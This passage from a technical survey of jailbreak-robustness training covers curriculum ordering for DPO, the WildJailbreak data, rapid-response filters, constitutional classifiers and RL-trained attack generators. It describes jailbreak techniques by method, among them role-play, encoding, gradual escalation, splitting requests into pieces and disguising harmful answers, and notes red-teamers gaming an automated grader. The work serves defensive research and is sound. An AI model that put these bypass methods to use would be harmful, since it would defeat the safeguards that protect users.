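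Staged-Competence changes several things at once, so the researchers also tested simpler methods. One of them, Sequential, uses a fixed easy-to-hard order but is otherwise the same as ordinary DPO. It lowered harmful answers by about 4 points, compared with 13.6 for Staged-Competence. On Qwen3-8B, it barely changed the success rate of prefill attacks (59.3% compared with 60.0%).

An earlier version of the paper, which used one training run per method, gives a more detailed breakdown. The figures below are averages over the three models, and ASR covers only prefilling and GCG.

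| Method | Reference updates | Order of examples | Harmful answers | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | no | shuffled | 21.8% | 31.2% |
| Sequential | no | fixed, easy to hard | 13.7% | 25.6% |
| Square-root competence | no | growing pool | 17.1% | 25.3% |
| Curri-DPO | yes | three buckets, each shuffled | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| Staged-Competence | yes | three buckets, each with a growing pool | 5.7% | 11.3% |

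In these runs, fixed order alone lowered harmful answers by 8 points out of 16. In the later version, which used three seeds per method, the estimate was about 4 points, so single runs can badly overstate the effect. The effect also depends on the model. In the early version, Sequential achieved nearly all of the full method's reduction in harmful answers on LLaMA-3-8B (11.4 of 12.2 points) but only a quarter of it on Qwen3-8B (7.2 of 28.9).

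Sequential may not be the best test of order, either, because training lasted five epochs and a fixed sequence would presumably start again from the easiest examples in each one. Staged-Competence completes its training on the easy third of the data before it reaches the harder examples. A single pass from easy to hard could have a larger or smaller effect than Sequential did.

#### The effect of updating the reference model

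Updating the reference model could help even without a curriculum. In DPO, the size of the update from each example is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so this factor is 0.5. Suppose the model's preference for the safe answer grows until it exceeds the reference's by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor falls to $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05, and the example has little further influence. If the current model then becomes the reference, the factor returns to 0.5 and the preference can grow by a similar amount again.

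With three stages, a model can therefore move much farther from where it started. Kumar and colleagues found that the final gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe answers was about three times as large as with ordinary DPO, and that it jumped whenever they updated the reference model. They interpret the jumps as a fresh training signal from each level of difficulty. But updating the reference model would produce a fresh signal even if the next bucket were no harder than the last.

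Reference updates can't be the whole explanation, because Curri-DPO also uses them and did much worse than Staged-Competence. But the experiment lacks an important control that would divide the examples into three random buckets and update the reference model after each one. If that worked nearly as well, a developer could skip the difficulty scores.

#### The schedule also selects examples

The growing pool changes how often the model trains on each example, as well as when. Easy examples are available for the whole stage and hard ones only near the end. Ignoring the tiny constant $c_0$ and assuming that batches come uniformly from the available pool, an example of difficulty $d$ gets

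$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 2(1-d)$$

times the average number of draws, where $u$ is the fraction of the stage completed. The easiest tenth of a bucket gets 19% of the draws and the hardest tenth gets 1%. Over five epochs, an example in the easiest tenth comes up about 9.5 times on average, while one in the hardest tenth comes up 0.5 times. The schedule comes close to discarding the hardest examples in each bucket.

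In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO to give more helpful answers. They compared training in random order, training from easy to hard, and training in random order on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the data. Shuffling the easy examples worked about as well as sorting them, and they attribute most of the benefit to leaving out the hard ones.

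To test whether the hard examples were simply mislabelled, Gao and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40%, but this didn't help. Larger models could use more of the hard data. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. They conclude that some examples are beyond a model's capacity.

Their experiment concerns helpfulness, so it doesn't show that hard safety examples are harmful. It does suggest that Kumar and colleagues could add another control by recording how often Staged-Competence draws each example, then training on the same draws in shuffled order. If the original order still did better, the difference would be due to order rather than selection.

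### Curricula for image classifiers

Curricula have been used for longer in adversarial training for images, where an attack makes small changes to pixels and searching longer usually finds a stronger attack. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), researchers turned to curricula because models trained only on the strongest attacks can overfit to them.

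*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a simple version. Training starts with the weakest attack. When accuracy on validation images, measured against every attack up to the current strength, has not improved for ten epochs, the procedure restores the best version of the model and makes the attack one step stronger. According to the survey, such methods improve accuracy on ordinary images, preserve robustness and shorten training.

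*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced a later method that stops each search for an adversarial image early and trains on images near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. As the classifier improves, the search takes more steps to fool it, so the difficulty rises without a fixed timetable. The method did better than two earlier curricula and standard adversarial training. Self-play between an attacker and a chat model can produce a similar progression.

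Models trained with these curricula can still fail against attacks stronger than those in training. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports results for traffic-sign classifiers trained with a curriculum. In this case, an attack's strength is the largest change it may make to a pixel.

| Strength used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
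|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.1% | 20.7% |
| 8 | 98.7% | 38.2% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 64.0% |
| 32 | 65.6% | 38.1% |

Starting with easier examples did not make the classifiers trained on weak attacks robust, and training at strength 32 reduced accuracy on ordinary signs by a third. The test attacks all belong to the same family as the training attacks, so at most they resemble unseen variants of those attacks.

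The image results are only a loose guide to refusal training because image curricula generate new attacks against the current model, while Kumar and colleagues reorder a fixed set of examples.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers on fixed examples, without adversarial attacks. They compared easy-first, hard-first and random order, each with a training set that started small and grew. They found no statistically significant benefit from any of the three over standard training.

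Their random-order control separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of a growing training set. Without it, a researcher could wrongly credit the easy-first order for a small gain that came from the growing set. Kumar and colleagues have no equivalent control, such as a pool that grows in random order.

Wu and colleagues did find that easy-first order, but not hard-first order, helped when training was very short and when many labels were wrong. Safety fine-tuning is often short, and its labels can be bad, as the cleaning of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF showed. A curriculum may therefore help more in this setting, although fine-tuning a language model is very different from training an image classifier from scratch.

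### Mixed results from other language-model training

Results from reasoning and reward modelling are mixed on whether ordering training examples from easy to hard helps. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful negative result. They used artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. For one kind of arithmetic problem, they trained models on examples that took one to five steps and tested them on examples that took up to 18.

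They tried easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules with the same number of updates, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. No schedule consistently beat random sampling. On arithmetic problems of 11 or more steps, for example, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 3% to 27% with random order and 28% with easy-to-hard order.

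*Ladders of Thought* (2026) reports the opposite for reasoning problems. Easy-to-hard order beat random order, hard-to-easy was the worst, and a curriculum that adapted during training was the best. *mR3* (2025), on training models to evaluate answers in many languages, also found that easy-to-hard order worked best on its validation set.

The studies may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Mordig and colleagues count reasoning steps or elements in a problem, while *mR3* uses how often another model answers correctly and then text length. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares forward and reverse order on mathematics problems, using five kinds of difficulty measure. Order could substantially change the results, but no curriculum was best in every case.

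In refusal training, a result for one difficulty score may therefore not hold for another. Sorting the same data by harmful rate instead of embedding similarity could change the order and perhaps the conclusion. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a better encoder would improve their ordering.

### Easy-first and hardest-first results

The results of Kumar and colleagues might seem to conflict with the hardest-half experiment, but the two studies mostly measure different things.

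The hardest-half result is mainly about selection, because that model never trained on the easier jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues used both the easy and hard parts of the data, though not equally often. The hardest-half study also started with safety-tuned models and trained them on jailbreaks, whereas Kumar and colleagues taught models with no safety behaviour to refuse plain harmful requests. A model that can't yet refuse may benefit from easy examples that would teach a safety-tuned model almost nothing.

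"Hard" also has more than one meaning here. The harmful rate and the preference alignment margin describe the model's behaviour before training. Gao and colleagues measured the loss on each example after training a model on other examples, so their hard examples are those that remain difficult after that training. A jailbreak can succeed 90% of the time before training and still be easy to fix. It could therefore make sense both to train on jailbreaks with high harmful rates and to drop preference pairs that a model can't learn.

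Neither refusal study compared easy-first with hard-first order on the same examples. Gupta and colleagues came close, because their Hard and Random sets contain the same jailbreaks. If both runs had finished, any difference beyond chance would have been due to order. Adding an easiest-first run and evaluating all three at the end would test order on jailbreaks with little extra compute. Using several seeds and an attack family absent from the pool would make the test stronger.

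Gupta and colleagues propose a different curriculum for future work, starting with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks and gradually adding jailbreaks with high harmful rates. It is meant to limit over-refusal, which ordering harmful requests from easy to hard does not address directly. No published study seems to have tried this curriculum yet, or to have independently replicated Staged-Competence.

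## Red-team data collected from people, and variants grown from it

A selection rule can only pick techniques already in the pool. WildJailbreak, the pool used in many of the experiments so far, takes its techniques from real chatbot users. Other developers pay people to attack a model, or take a few reported jailbreaks and have a language model write more in the same style. The collection method largely determines which jailbreak families the pool contains.

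### Mining tactics from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers built WildJailbreak, starting from two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some users in these logs had attacked the model without being asked to.

The researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged. They sent each prompt to a lightly safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters and kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer, about 16,850 in all. After reading around 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the harmful request from the tactics in every prompt and defined any tactic not yet on the list. This gave 105,438 tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters with similar definitions.

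A tactic here is much smaller than a jailbreak family. Examples include putting a content warning before the harmful part and presenting harm as humour. The average prompt combined more than six tactics.

The paper argues that real users are more inventive than the known sources of jailbreaks. It lists 510 clusters of tactics in 666 DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts and 162 in 400 prompts from PAIR. These totals aren't comparable with the total for the chat logs, which had far more prompts (16,850). Per prompt, the DAN set had slightly more tactics than the chat logs (6.57 against 6.26), and PAIR had fewer (4.64).

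The small overlap between the two logs is better evidence of variety. One had 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903, so only about 740 can have appeared in both. A third log would probably have added many new clusters, although GPT-4 may sometimes have defined the same tactic in two ways.

The collection method also misses some kinds of attack. Single-turn conversations can't include gradual steering over many turns, and ordinary users rarely write optimised suffixes. Encoded prompts are probably scarce too, because the filter kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer, and a weak model usually fails to decode encoded text, as Wei and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

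To turn the tactics into training data, the researchers had GPT-4 write 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories. Mixtral or GPT-4 then rewrote these requests as jailbreaks, each using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer risky. Models also wrote the target answers, so people supplied only the tactics.

Recombining tactics at random produced fairly varied attacks. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming and PAIR were about equally likely to find one attack that worked (79.9% and 78.6%). When the researchers averaged the chances of finding one, two, three, four or five distinct attacks within 30 tries, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%.

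### What each type of data contributes

WildJailbreak has four types of prompt, each paired with an answer.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Adversarial | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The plain harmless prompts share keywords or sensitive subjects with harmful ones. The adversarial harmless prompts are innocent requests written with the same tactics as the jailbreaks.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general instruction examples, with refusals removed, plus 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 of each type. They then repeated the training without some of the types. The first three columns below show ASR, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

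| WildJailbreak data used | Plain harmful requests | DAN templates | WildJailbreak test | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
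| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Training on plain requests did little against jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and cut the success of DAN templates by about a third. The model trained only on adversarial prompts still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests.

As expected, leaving out the harmless data made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Less obviously, it also made the model much weaker against DAN templates. These attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time when the model trained on the harmful types alone, compared with 14.0% when it trained on all four types. Among models trained only on adversarial prompts, the figures were 44.3% without harmless examples and 16.0% with them.

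A model trained only on harmful examples may learn to refuse any prompt written in WildJailbreak's style. That works very well on WildJailbreak's own test prompts, where the harmful-only model had the lowest ASR, but not on templates in a different style. Harmless prompts in the same style remove that shortcut, as they probably did in Gupta and colleagues' mixed sets. ASR on the WildJailbreak test rose in that experiment, but it might have fallen on DAN templates.

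Each row is a single training run, and the DAN test has only 300 prompts. Still, gaps of more than 20 points are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. The WildJailbreak test uses held-out prompts. The DAN templates come from another source, but they are role-play in ordinary language, which the chat logs also contain. This makes them closer to unseen variants than to an unseen family.

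XSTest alone would have missed most of the over-refusal. The model trained only on harmful prompts refused 10.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the model trained on all four types refused 8.8%. The low over-refusal figures for Staged-Competence came only from XSTest.

### A tenth of the data gave most of the gain

The researchers also varied the amount of WildJailbreak data, using all four types each time.

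| Examples used | Plain harmful requests | DAN templates | WildJailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 20,000 | 6.9% | 22.3% | 4.3% |
| 40,000 | 6.3% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| 80,000 | 4.4% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| 120,000 | 3.8% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| 200,000 | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Although the paper concludes that scale matters for robust safety, the first 20,000 examples produced 96% of the total reduction in ASR on held-out prompts and 84% of the reduction on DAN templates. ASR kept falling slowly after that. General ability hardly changed at any size.

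This leaves little room for a selection rule to improve results on held-out prompts. If the smaller sets were random samples, a perfect choice of 20,000 examples could have lowered ASR on the WildJailbreak test by at most 4.3 points. A better choice could have made a visible difference on DAN templates, where there were 22 points left to gain. However, this model started with almost no refusals, so much of the early gain may have come from learning to refuse at all.

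### How later studies use WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak has become a standard source of training data. In 2025 and 2026, Yin and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and the Qwen team selected training prompts from it. Other projects use it to generate new attacks. *ReSI* (2026) applies three automated attack methods to harmful requests from WildJailbreak's training split, then uses the successful attacks to guide further safety training. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains a population of prompt-rewriting models against a population of guards, and both sides draw on WildJailbreak and HarmBench.

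Many published results on selection rely on this one dataset, so they share its gaps. Its tactics come from chats recorded no later than mid-2024. If gradual steering and encoded text are rare in the pool, hardest-first selection, uncertainty sampling and core sets will all produce training sets that lack them, and a test on WildJailbreak's own prompts won't reveal that they are missing.

### Training a filter from one example of each attack

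Users will find new jailbreaks after release, no matter how carefully the developer collected examples beforehand. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested how well a system can adapt after someone has spotted a few successful attacks.

The researchers start with one example of each attack strategy and use a language model to write more, a process they call jailbreak proliferation. Given the example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarises its strategy and writes a new jailbreak that applies the same strategy to a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers then fine-tune the guard model Llama Guard 2, which here screens only prompts, on the generated jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They set the guard model's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless training prompts as before.

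Software produced the study's "observed" jailbreaks, so they simulate reports from real attackers. The study covers six strategies, each with an altered form that appears only in the test.

| Strategy | Form used in training | Altered form in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model rewrites the request until it works | Also translates or misspells words and adds stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a code or table task | Hides it in a paragraph task |
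| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label instead of a refusal | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Steers the conversation gradually | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in one of two ways | Uses a third encoding |

On average across three chat models, the retrained guard cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the strategies it was trained on, and more than 15-fold on the altered attacks.

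Proliferation accounts for much of this. When the guard trained on repeated copies of the single observed example of each strategy, ASR was 12% across the trained and altered attacks combined. With 1,000 attempts at new variants per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from variety. The variants keep the technique but change the harmful request, which presumably teaches the guard to recognise the technique whatever the topic.

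The number of variants mattered more than their quality. Writing them with the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the attack success rate by roughly 40%, though some steps up in model strength raised it. Some variants lost either the technique they were meant to copy or the request they were assigned.

Peng and colleagues compared the guard with simpler filters trained on the same examples. One used text-matching rules that a language model wrote to fit each jailbreak. With one example per strategy, these rules cut ASR more than 15-fold on the trained attacks, but they lost far more of their effect on the altered ones than the fine-tuned guard did. A classifier based on prompt embeddings also deteriorated more than the guard. How well data from recorded attacks protects a system can therefore depend heavily on whether the system learns the wording or something more general.

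#### How new the altered attacks were

The altered attacks are unseen variants, but some of them combine techniques from the guard's training data. The ReNeLLM examples in training included translation, misspelling and stray characters, the same changes the altered PAIR attack makes. The altered Crescendo attack combines gradual steering with encoding, and the guard was trained on both, although not on the same encodings. The experiment never leaves a whole strategy out of training, so it doesn't measure robustness to an unseen family of attacks.

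Filters can do badly on those. *AdaptiveGuard* reports that an existing guard, LlamaGuard-8B, caught 50% of jailbreaks that used a role-play template, 20% of those that hid the request in code and 12% of those that encoded it in Base64.

The result also concerns an input filter, and the chat model's own refusals did not change. A filter that learns to recognise a technique can block every prompt that uses it, including harmless ones. Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on ordinary user prompts from WildChat, where it rose only slightly. They acknowledge that training the filter on harmless prompts from the same source may have helped. They did not test harmless requests written in the style of the six attacks, the kind of prompt on which Gupta and colleagues found refusal rates above 80%.

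Rapid response also has a more basic limit, because somebody has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check after the fact can catch it. They say the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges but may be inadequate when a single answer can do serious harm.

### What laboratories have published since

Anthropic repeated the experiment with attacks that people wrote, using about 16,000 prompts from an earlier programme in which outside red-teamers attacked Claude through a set of filters (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). The company split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. ASR on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

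Splitting by date is a more realistic test than altering known attacks by hand, because the later prompts include whatever the red-teamers thought of next. But they worked on the same ten questions throughout and probably kept refining promising ideas, so most of the later prompts are likely to be held-out prompts or unseen variants. The report doesn't give a separate figure for techniques that first appeared in the later half. It also doesn't compare the classifier with one trained directly on the earlier prompts, so it doesn't show how much the generated variants contributed.

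Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could add days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions about advanced biology, with false positives on one set rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company responded when Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether it used generated variants or whether the classifier became better at stopping other techniques.

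Production systems have started to automate the whole process, from finding failures to retraining on them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that monitors live traffic for new jailbreak techniques and for harmful topics it doesn't yet cover. After each confirmed failure, the system generates similar examples, validates them, filters them using the current guard and retrains. Validation should catch some of the poor copies that Peng and colleagues found. Filtering is a form of selection, and it makes sense if it favours examples the current guard gets wrong.

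More training data will not fix every weakness. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that further adversarial testing found two broad kinds of attack that the company's earlier filters missed. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using harmless names for dangerous chemicals.

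The earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer, and each could look innocent on its own. Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, which cut successful attacks by human red-teamers by more than half. Training the old classifiers on variants of the new attacks might have helped a little, but a classifier can't determine what "food flavourings" stands for in an answer unless it also reads the prompt.

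### Realism and new techniques

The best argument for human data is that people change their approach when the old one stops working. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which participants tried, among other things, role-play, encoding, gradual escalation, text in images and splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models. The most successful participants rephrased questions to sound innocent, or asked for very long answers that would score well with the automated grader. A fixed list of attacks would have missed both approaches, though training on the second would have limited value because it exploited the grading more than the filter.

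Chat logs are realistic in a different way, because they record what people do without a bounty or instructions. The jailbreaks in them seem to change fairly slowly. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and found that its confidence scores drifted gradually over the following months. They expect such a detector to become ineffective eventually, but recorded attacks may stay useful against ordinary misuse for some time. Determined attackers who study the defence are harder to stop, and chat logs may contain few examples of their attacks.

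According to *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), human red-teaming can also reveal subtle failures that depend on context and that predefined tests tend to miss.

### Cost, size and overfitting

Attacks written by people are expensive to collect. The programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* had 183 active participants, who worked an estimated 4,720 hours. Anthropic paid them $95,000, or about $20 an hour. Later bounties for a universal jailbreak were as high as $26,000, which Anthropic calculates is $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. That was the average time for the four people who answered all eight questions in a later public challenge.

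Many red-team prompts can also fail to draw harmful answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that when a sample of the red-teamers' prompts was sent to a model with no safety training, only about 16% drew a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. Participants had probably changed the questions so much to get past the filter that the answers were no longer dangerous. Ordinary safety training lowered the figure only to 14%, and adding filters on both the prompt and the answer lowered it to 0.5%. Training a model to refuse all of these prompts would teach it to refuse many questions that may no longer be harmful.

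Better defences make the shortage worse. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newer filters after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, which reflects well on the filters but gives a developer very little to train on.

Searching ordinary conversations also takes work. Piet and colleagues read 1,200 suspicious prompts from WildChat by hand to find 54 jailbreaks they had missed. WildTeaming avoids most of this labour by using models to filter the logs and extract tactics, and so turned 200 prompts read by hand into a dataset of more than 260,000 examples.

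The other worry is overfitting to recorded attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* includes a model trained on older public safety data, including a collection of DAN prompts. Its attack success rate on DAN templates was 27.3%, compared with 66.0% for the model with no safety data. On the WildJailbreak test, its rate was 67.7%, hardly better than the 71.0% without safety training. Training on all of WildJailbreak protected better even against DAN templates, with a rate of 14.0%.

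The DAN prompts do not fully explain this. The older data also included human preference collections in which Kumar and colleagues found that many of the "better" answers are unsafe, and the model trained on that data answered more plain harmful requests than before. Still, the pattern resembles the results for the text-matching rules in *Rapid Response*, which worked well on attacks like those they came from and much less well on altered ones. Generating variants helps reduce this kind of overfitting but does not add techniques that nobody has recorded.

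### Human and automated attacks as training data

Few studies directly compare attacks written by people with automated ones as training data, but *AttentionSwitch* does. Its defence rejected 98.32% of attacks on average after training only on human-crafted jailbreaks and 97.18% after training only on GCG suffixes.

That is a small advantage for human-crafted attacks, and the design of the test may explain it. The average covers nine kinds of attack, including the kind used in training. Human-crafted jailbreaks were also harder for the undefended models than GCG was. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, rejected 71.9% of human-crafted jailbreaks and 90.6% of GCG attacks. If training on human-crafted jailbreaks raised rejection of those jailbreaks by an extra ten points, the average would rise by 1.1 points, which is the whole gap between human-crafted training and GCG training. The human-crafted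 prompts came from four public collections, including WildJailbreak, so a model may have written some of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* trained its filters mostly on synthetic text and on attacks from automated pipelines. The researchers tested a later version, trained in a similar way, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques and text changes left out of its data augmentation. The system blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. Some of these techniques came from published jailbreaks and internal red-teaming, so people still helped to design the test. But the filter generalised well without a large set of human attacks to train on.

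Developers can combine several sources of attacks. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), adversarial training commonly uses attacks from human red-teamers, prompted language models and production traffic. The paper also describes OpenAI's automated attacker, which found more working attacks than human red-teamers did on a set of unfamiliar tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that such comparisons are hard to judge because participants range from experts to beginners and a program can make far more attempts than a person. A count of successful attacks is also a poor guide to their value for training if most of them share one technique.

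## Attack generators trained to stay diverse

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to generate new attacks for as long as there is compute to run it. The only feedback it needs is a classifier that labels whether each attack worked. But a generator rewarded only for successful attacks usually settles on one or two techniques, and a target model trained on its output learns to refuse little else. Recent methods try to keep the attacks varied by changing which ones are rewarded or which ones the target trains on.

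### How a generator collapses

In the usual setup, the generator writes a prompt $x$, the target model answers, and the classifier's probability that the answer is harmful becomes the reward $r(x)$. A penalty keeps the generator close to the model it started from, so that its prompts stay readable. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the distribution of prompts that balances the two perfectly:

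$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of the prompt under the starting model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model uses role-play and hypothetical questions equally often, and they earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. Without the penalty, the best policy always uses role-play. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Yun and colleagues' experiments, role-play is still $e^3$ (about 20) times as likely as hypothetical questions and makes up 95% of the output. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers its share to 57%, but the reward then does little to steer the generator toward attacks that work.

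In practice, training tends to produce a narrower range of prompts than the formula implies. A generator in the basic setup learns only from the prompts it has just written, so once role-play prompts start to score well, it writes fewer hypothetical questions and is less likely to find one that works well. Yun and colleagues show six sample prompts from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and all six are near-copies of one question about getting into a secure network.

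A target model trained on such prompts can bring its loss close to zero by learning to refuse only one kind of request. Yun and colleagues trained four small chat models on attacks from a REINFORCE generator. On average, the models blocked nearly every new attack from that generator but gave harmful answers to 55% of those from the generator with the most varied attacks.

### Four selection rules

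A novelty reward gives the generator a higher score for prompts that are far from its earlier ones in embedding space, much as core-set selection picks prompts far from those already chosen. Rewording a prompt can be enough to raise the score. Yun and colleagues' generator with this reward did fairly well on embedding distance, but its sample prompts were all about weaknesses in computer networks.

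A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample prompts in proportion to a score instead of looking for the highest reward. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log p_\theta(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is how likely the generator is to write $x$, $R(x)$ is the right-hand side of the formula above, and $Z$ is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the generator writes a successful prompt more often than its score justifies, the loss pushes that prompt's probability down. The generator can also learn from stored prompts, which helps it remember techniques it has stopped using. But it still has to find a technique before it can sample it, and hard ones rarely pay at first.

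The other two rules concern the target's training. Retraining the target on the attacks found so far makes those attacks stop working, so the generator has to find different ones. This resembles hardest-first selection with scores that keep changing as the target improves. Replay puts old successful attacks back into the target's training so that it stays resistant to them while it learns to resist new ones.

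### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues combine a GFlowNet with periodic retraining of the target. Their cycle works as follows:

1. Train the generator against the target for 1,000 steps, saving every prompt whose reward passes a threshold.
2. Instruct the target to refuse each saved prompt, and fine-tune it on the refusals.
3. Reset the generator to its starting weights and empty its store of prompts.
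4. Repeat, for 5,000 steps in all.

Without the reset, a trained generator would keep trying prompts similar to those it had already learned to produce. After the last round, the researchers train a generator to imitate the successful prompts from every round, and take the final training set from its output. Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours, or 6%.

To compare methods, they fine-tuned each target on 1,024 prompts from one generator and attacked it with prompts from the other generators. Each generator had the same number of reward queries. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the four targets.

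| Target trained on | REINFORCE attacks | Novelty-reward attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Novelty reward | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training on any generator's prompts protects a model well against new prompts from the same generator. Only prompts from Active Attacks protect nearly as well against the other generators' prompts. Every training set had 1,024 prompts, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

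#### What the 400-fold gain means

The abstract of *Active Attacks* reports a relative gain of more than 400 times over the plain GFlowNet. This is the ratio of the first figure to the second in the row for one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Target | Active Attacks against a GFlowNet-trained target | GFlowNet attacks against an Active Attacks-trained target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | about 450 |
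| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% | undefined |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% | 0.65% | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | 120 |

The abstract describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two figures come from different attacks on different targets. Their ratio is also sensitive to chance. If each test used 1,024 prompts, which fits the reported averages, 0.07% is two successes across all three runs, and a third would have cut the ratio to about 320. The absolute gap is a better summary. Active Attacks got through the other method's defence 24 to 31 percentage points more often than the reverse, although the higher rates had standard deviations of 7 to 37 points between runs.

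The two directions also differ in difficulty, because the first round of Active Attacks is an ordinary GFlowNet attacking the original target. The target trained on Active Attacks was therefore probably trained on prompts much like the GFlowNet's, but the GFlowNet-trained target had no training on prompts like those from the later rounds.

#### Variety of topic, on short prompts

These attacks are only a rough guide to jailbreaks. The generator could write at most 20 tokens, roughly 15 words, and the sample prompts are plain questions with no disguise. Yun and colleagues measure variety by category of harm, and their samples cover 6 of 11 categories. All the generators in the cross-attack test had the same length limit and reward classifier, so the test attacks are closer to held-out prompts on new topics than to an unseen family of attacks.

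Some of the "attacks" aren't harmful. One sample asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labels as specialised advice, and another asks how to get a US senator's phone number. A model that learns to refuse these questions will over-refuse. Yun and colleagues checked that scores on six tests of general ability held up, but they did not measure over-refusal, and without that measurement near-perfect blocking is much less impressive.

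The prompts did transfer between models. Yun and colleagues took the 1,024 prompts they had found against the smallest Qwen model and used them to fine-tune nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models blocked over 97% of attacks. When trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts instead, most of them blocked 56% to 91%, except Llama-3.1-8B, which blocked over 99% with either set.

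### Self-RedTeam

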